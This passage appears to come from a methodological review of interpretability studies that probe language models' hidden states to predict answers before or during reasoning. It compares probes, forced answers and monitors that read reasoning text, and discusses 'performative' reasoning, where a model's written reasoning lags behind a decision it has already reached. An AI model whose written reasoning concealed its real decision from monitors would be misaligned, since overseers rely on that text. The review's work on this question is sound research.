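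The two checks can give different results, so the result of forcing an answer depends on the method. For Gemma 2 9B on sports, the ellipsis changed 52% of the correct answers. The no-reasoning prompt must have preserved at least 75% of them, because the model's accuracy was 77.8% with that prompt and 89.0% with reasoning.

Qwen 2.5 7B's results on anachronisms show why the missing comparison matters. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%, so it changed at least about 12% of the answers, yet the probe predicted the final answers with an AUROC of 1.000. The probe seems to have done better than the forced answer, but this may be because the model favours one answer too strongly when it can't reason. In that case, its forced-answer probabilities could rank the questions as well as the probe does, and only the cut-off between the two answers would be wrong.

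Cox and colleagues attribute the low scores on deduction to models working out the answer during the reasoning. The averages across tasks fit this explanation better than the results for individual models do. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on deduction and had the highest probe score there (0.878), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest (0.688). The scores may also be low because q was closer to 0.5 on this task, which would limit any probe. Sampling continuations from the colon would show whether it was.

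In an earlier study, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used similar probes to save computation. They trained linear probes on the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the answer it would give after writing an explanation. They skipped the explanation only when the probe's confidence passed a threshold, which they set so that at least 90% of such predictions were right on separate validation questions. Across 27 text classification datasets, this reduced inference computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

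The threshold is a kind of confidence control, since it tends to select questions with q near 0 or 1. Ashok and May compared the result with full reasoning. This comparison shows that the probe is useful, but not that it beats an immediate answer. They also found that predictions were less accurate when the model went on to write more, and that the probe's mistakes tended to fall on questions the model got wrong. We would expect both findings if q is closer to 0.5 on harder questions.

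### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did include forced answers. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both have four options. At each stage of the reasoning, three methods tried to predict the model's final choice:

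- a probe that takes a weighted average of the hidden states so far, with learned weights
- a forced answer from the same model
- a monitor, here another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), that read the reasoning so far and could decline to name an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The table gives the average difference in slope between the accuracy curves. A large value means that the monitor's accuracy was still rising toward that of a method with little room left to improve.

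| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Their forced-answer results support part of this account without a probe, because on easy questions a model made to answer at the beginning usually gives the same answer as it does after reasoning. The early answer can therefore be read from the model's output by forcing a response, even though the written reasoning doesn't yet state it.

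The gap between the probe and the monitor partly reflects the monitor's instructions. Gemini, the monitor, could probably have answered many of the MMLU-Redux questions itself, but the researchers let it decline so that it would report only what the reasoning indicated. The gap shows how long the text takes to reveal an answer. A monitor that was free to guess would probably have done better early on.

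In smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe improved as the reasoning went on and became more accurate than the forced answer, whose accuracy stayed flat. The gap might reflect information beyond the immediate answer, but Boppana and colleagues suspect that the flat accuracy was partly due to the forcing prompt, which interrupts the model with text it didn't write.

A calibrated probe trained to predict the final answer estimates q, the chance that the reasoning will end at that answer, not how strongly the model favours it now. In the worked case, a perfect probe would report 0.9 while the forced answer had a probability of 0.6, and the remaining reasoning would still be helping to settle the answer. Accuracy plots can't show this difference, because a forced answer counts as a match whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99. Boppana and colleagues thought resampling would take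 too much compute for models of this size, so they have no separate estimate of q.

One analysis grouped responses by the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or above and never dropped below 90%. In these responses, 2.0% of reasoning steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realization or a change of course, compared with 4.5% in the others. This is consistent with such steps reflecting real uncertainty, although question difficulty could explain both the probe's lower confidence and the higher rate of these steps. Tests of whether the probe's prediction changed just before or after such steps gave mixed results that depended on the model, dataset and window size.

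None of this affects the use of probes to stop early, where the goal is a good estimate of q. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens.

### Tool calls

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (April 2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a request and a list of tools, such as a weather lookup. The models either called a tool or didn't. Linear probes on the model's state just before the first reasoning token predicted the eventual action with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

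Esakkiraja and colleagues report no forced-choice probabilities or sampled continuations to compare with these scores. A forced choice would have been easy to obtain, because Qwen3-4B can run without reasoning and the study uses that mode in its steering experiments. Without the comparison, the scores show that the action can be predicted from the prompt's final state, but not that the model has a decision that would be missing from its immediate output.

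A text classifier might also predict many of the actions from features of the prompts. In one benchmark, When2Call, the list of tools can be empty, which leaves nothing to call. The other benchmark combines a collection in which the tools don't fit the request with a collection of simple requests that the tools do fit.

Probe scores dipped early, about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and recovered to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. It may do so in individual cases, but more text can't make the action less predictable on average, because neither the best possible accuracy nor the best possible AUROC can fall with more text. The dip therefore more likely reflects limits on what a linear probe can find in a single token's state at that point.

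### Choosing "a" or "an"

English articles offer a shorter version of the same problem. A model makes a binary next-token decision between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun that determines which is right. A probe that seems to detect whether the coming noun starts with a vowel sound may only be detecting the model's preference for "an".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. They argue that being able to decode the later word is not enough, because a probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though writing that sequence requires no plan.

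*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests whether a model's state just before the article already predicts the noun. The paper fits a linear map from that state to the final state one token later, from which the model predicts the next word. In late layers of three small models, the word that actually followed the article was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, well above the rate at randomly chosen positions. A preference between "a" and "an" can't identify a particular noun, so the earlier state contains more than the model's confidence in the article.

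Kim and Lee kept only cases in which the model's top predictions matched both the article and the following word in the text. This probably favours cases where the model was confident, so 90% is likely to overstate how well a typical noun can be forecast. They applied the same filter to the random positions, but the model's confidence could still differ between the two groups.

They then tested whether the forecast affects the article. They had already found a direction in the models' token vectors that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds, and it correctly classified nearly all words whose spelling suggests the wrong article, such as "hour" and "university". They mapped this direction back to the position before the article and replaced each state's component along it with the average for the opposite article. At the best layers, this flipped 84% to 90% of the articles. If the filter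 did favour large margins, it selected articles that were harder to flip, which makes this result more impressive.

Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". They identified internal features associated with the planned noun in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them by five helped on examples a model had got wrong. Both changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct. Boosting random features didn't help.

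They take the asymmetry to mean that planning matters most when a model has to override its usual preference for "a". But the asymmetry could also come from differences in margin, because the study measures effects as changes in probability. Lowering the correct article's margin by 1 reduces its probability from 0.98 to 0.95 if the margin was 4, but from 0.60 to 0.35 if it was 0.4. If "a" usually wins by a larger margin than "an" does, the same change in margin will seem to matter much less for "a". Reporting the change in Δ would separate the two explanations.

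In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the model's state at a single token near the end of a question. The vector was 1.5 times the average difference in state between questions that suggest one noun, such as "eye", and questions that suggest another, such as "heart". This shifted both the later noun and the article before it in all 23 models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the state at that token influences both words. Without margins, though, the size of the shift can't show that one model plans more than another, because a less confident model would be easier to shift.

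### Predicting the share of continuations

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (November 2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues used q itself as the probing target. At each token of a piece of reasoning by Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, they sampled alternative continuations and recorded how often each final answer came up. They then trained linear probes to predict this distribution from the hidden state.

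They scored the probes by KL divergence, which here is the extra log loss compared with using the true shares, so the best possible score is zero. On ten algebra questions, the probes reached 0.11 at layer 8. Probes on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text reached 0.19, and always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85.

The second model controls for what the text alone reveals, and most of the predictive information was evidently available from the text. The remaining gap could mean that Llama's states contain information specific to Llama's own future output, or that the smaller Gemma model represents algebra less well. The probes were tested on other tokens from the same texts, and neighbouring tokens often have similar values of q, so the scores may not carry over to new questions. Forcing an answer at each token would also be useful, because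 it would show how much of the prediction could be made from the model's immediate preference alone.

### Margins in steering experiments

Many of these studies then steer the model by adding a vector to its hidden states to change its answer. If the answer changes, the direction has some causal influence. But the share of answers that flip also depends on how large the margins were before steering.

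A vector that shifts Δ by −3 flips every A choice with a margin below 3 and none with a margin above 3. The table shows the effect of this vector and a stronger one on the two mixes of cases used earlier.

| Condition | Share at margin 4 | Share at margin 0.4 | Flipped by a shift of 3 | Flipped by a shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Y | 20% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The vector shifts Δ equally in both conditions, but a shift of 3 flips four times as many answers in Y. If the shift is the same for every case, a plot of flip rate against steering strength shows how the margins are distributed. This may partly explain the results for Qwen3-4B's tool calls, where steering towards a tool call on When2Call flipped 16%, 38% and 62% of decisions at strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

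Sampling alone can flip the decision. If q is 0.9 and the first run ended in A, a second run without a steering vector will end in B 10% of the time. A steering experiment therefore needs a rerun at zero strength.

### Uncertainty and ease of steering

Zur and colleagues tested the link between uncertainty and steering. In their main example, Llama calculates the percentage profit or loss on a book. The right answer is a 3% profit, but once the model writes the word "loss", nearly all continuations end in a 3% loss. For each token, the researchers added a vector for the right answer from that token onwards and sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success as the right answer's share of continuations with steering minus its share without. Steering worked fairly well before the word "loss" and hardly at all after it. Across token positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with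 the right answer's share without steering, both on a logarithmic scale.

Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer before they commit to an answer. But the same pattern would appear if the steering vector always added the same amount to an answer's log-odds (the logarithm of its share divided by the remaining share). Adding 3 to the log-odds raises a share of 0.3 to 0.90, but a share of 0.001 only to 0.02. The vector could therefore act with equal strength before and after the word "loss" and still seem to stop working after it.

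The correlation also calls for caution because it comes from one question, and with ten continuations each success rate can have a standard error as large as 0.16. Steering that starts later has fewer tokens left to act on, although that would cause a gradual decline rather than the abrupt one observed. The correlation is also with the target answer's share, which is different from uncertainty. If the model always gives the target answer, there is no uncertainty, but steering success would be zero by definition.

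### Control directions

Cox and colleagues compared their probe directions with random orthogonal vectors of the same length. The probe direction flipped more answers in every combination of model and task, by the widest margin in the two biggest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Flip rates for the random vectors still levelled off at around 50%. The researchers think that strong steering in any direction eventually makes a model guess, which would flip half the answers on a balanced yes/no task.

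The probe direction acted only on questions the model had answered correctly, while the random vectors acted on 50 test questions regardless of correctness. If right answers have larger margins, as they usually do, the random vectors had smaller margins to overcome on average. The mismatch would then understate the probe direction's advantage, making the size of that advantage unreliable without threatening the conclusion that the direction matters.

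Random vectors are also a weak control. Suppose a vector points exactly along the direction that changes Δ and shifts it by 3. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of the same length would typically shift Δ by about 0.07, and an orthogonal one wouldn't shift it at all. Almost any direction related to the answer will therefore shift Δ more than a random vector does. This comparison rules out general disruption, but the vector could still be acting on the answer token alone.

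In the study by Cox and colleagues, the vector may have influenced the final answer directly, as they acknowledge, because they added it at every token, including the answer. They point to changes in the reasoning as evidence of a broader effect. In one case, a steered model generated the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then a conclusion that followed from it. But in a random sample of 200 answers that steering had made wrong, a judge model classified only 47 as having false statements and a conclusion that followed from them. In 108, the reasoning contained false statements and the conclusion didn't follow from them, which looks more like general disruption.

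Esakkiraja and colleagues used a more demanding control, a direction of similar norm that separates true from false statements in an unrelated logic task. It flipped no tool decisions. This also suggests that rerunning the models would rarely change their actions, so random variation probably doesn't explain the flips. However, this control was only a single direction.

Their data include some indirect evidence about margins. The table shows the average length of the reasoning before any steering, for decisions that later flipped at the highest steering strength and for those that didn't.

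| Model | Benchmark | Steered towards | Flipped out of 100 | Tokens, flipped | Tokens, not flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | No tool | 45 | 537 | 208 |
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | Tool | 62 | 420 | 158 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | No tool | 26 | 442 | 266 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | Tool | 53 | 431 | 307 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | No tool | 11 | 1,062 | 678 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | Tool | 21 | 542 | 261 |
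| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | No tool | 58 | 623 | 259 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | Tool | 79 | 716 | 709 |

(The paper gives 49% rather than 45 for the first row in another place.)

In all eight rows, the decisions that flipped had longer reasoning before steering than those that didn't, usually by a wide margin. Models tend to write more when a case is difficult, so the vector may have flipped mainly the close decisions. Longer reasoning also gives the vector more tokens to act on, which would produce the same pattern. Either explanation could also account for why Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning than without it (62% against 29% for tool calls on When2Call).

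### A fair steering comparison

A fair test requires first recording how close each decision was before steering. For an immediate choice, the measure is the margin |Δ|. For an answer after long reasoning, the equivalent is the absolute log-odds of q, |ln(q / (1 − q))|, which is 2.20 when q is 0.9. Using the forced-answer probability of 0.6 instead would give 0.41, making the same decision look much closer than it is.

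The researcher should then test every direction on the same cases, at the same layer and token positions, with vectors of equal length. The comparison set should include several random or orthogonal vectors and at least one direction from an unrelated task, each tried with both signs. If the claim is about an early decision, the researcher should stop adding the vector before the model states its answer, as Cox and colleagues suggest for future work.

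To compare two models, tasks or prompts, the researcher also has to match their margins, using the same weighting or pairing as for readout accuracy. The researcher should report flip rates separately for each band of margins, along with the flip rate at zero strength and the share of outputs with no readable answer. Strong steering often garbles the output, so a flip rate based only on readable answers may cover a small and unusual part of the sample.

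The change in Δ, or in the log-odds of q, is often more useful than the flip rate because it doesn't depend on the starting value.
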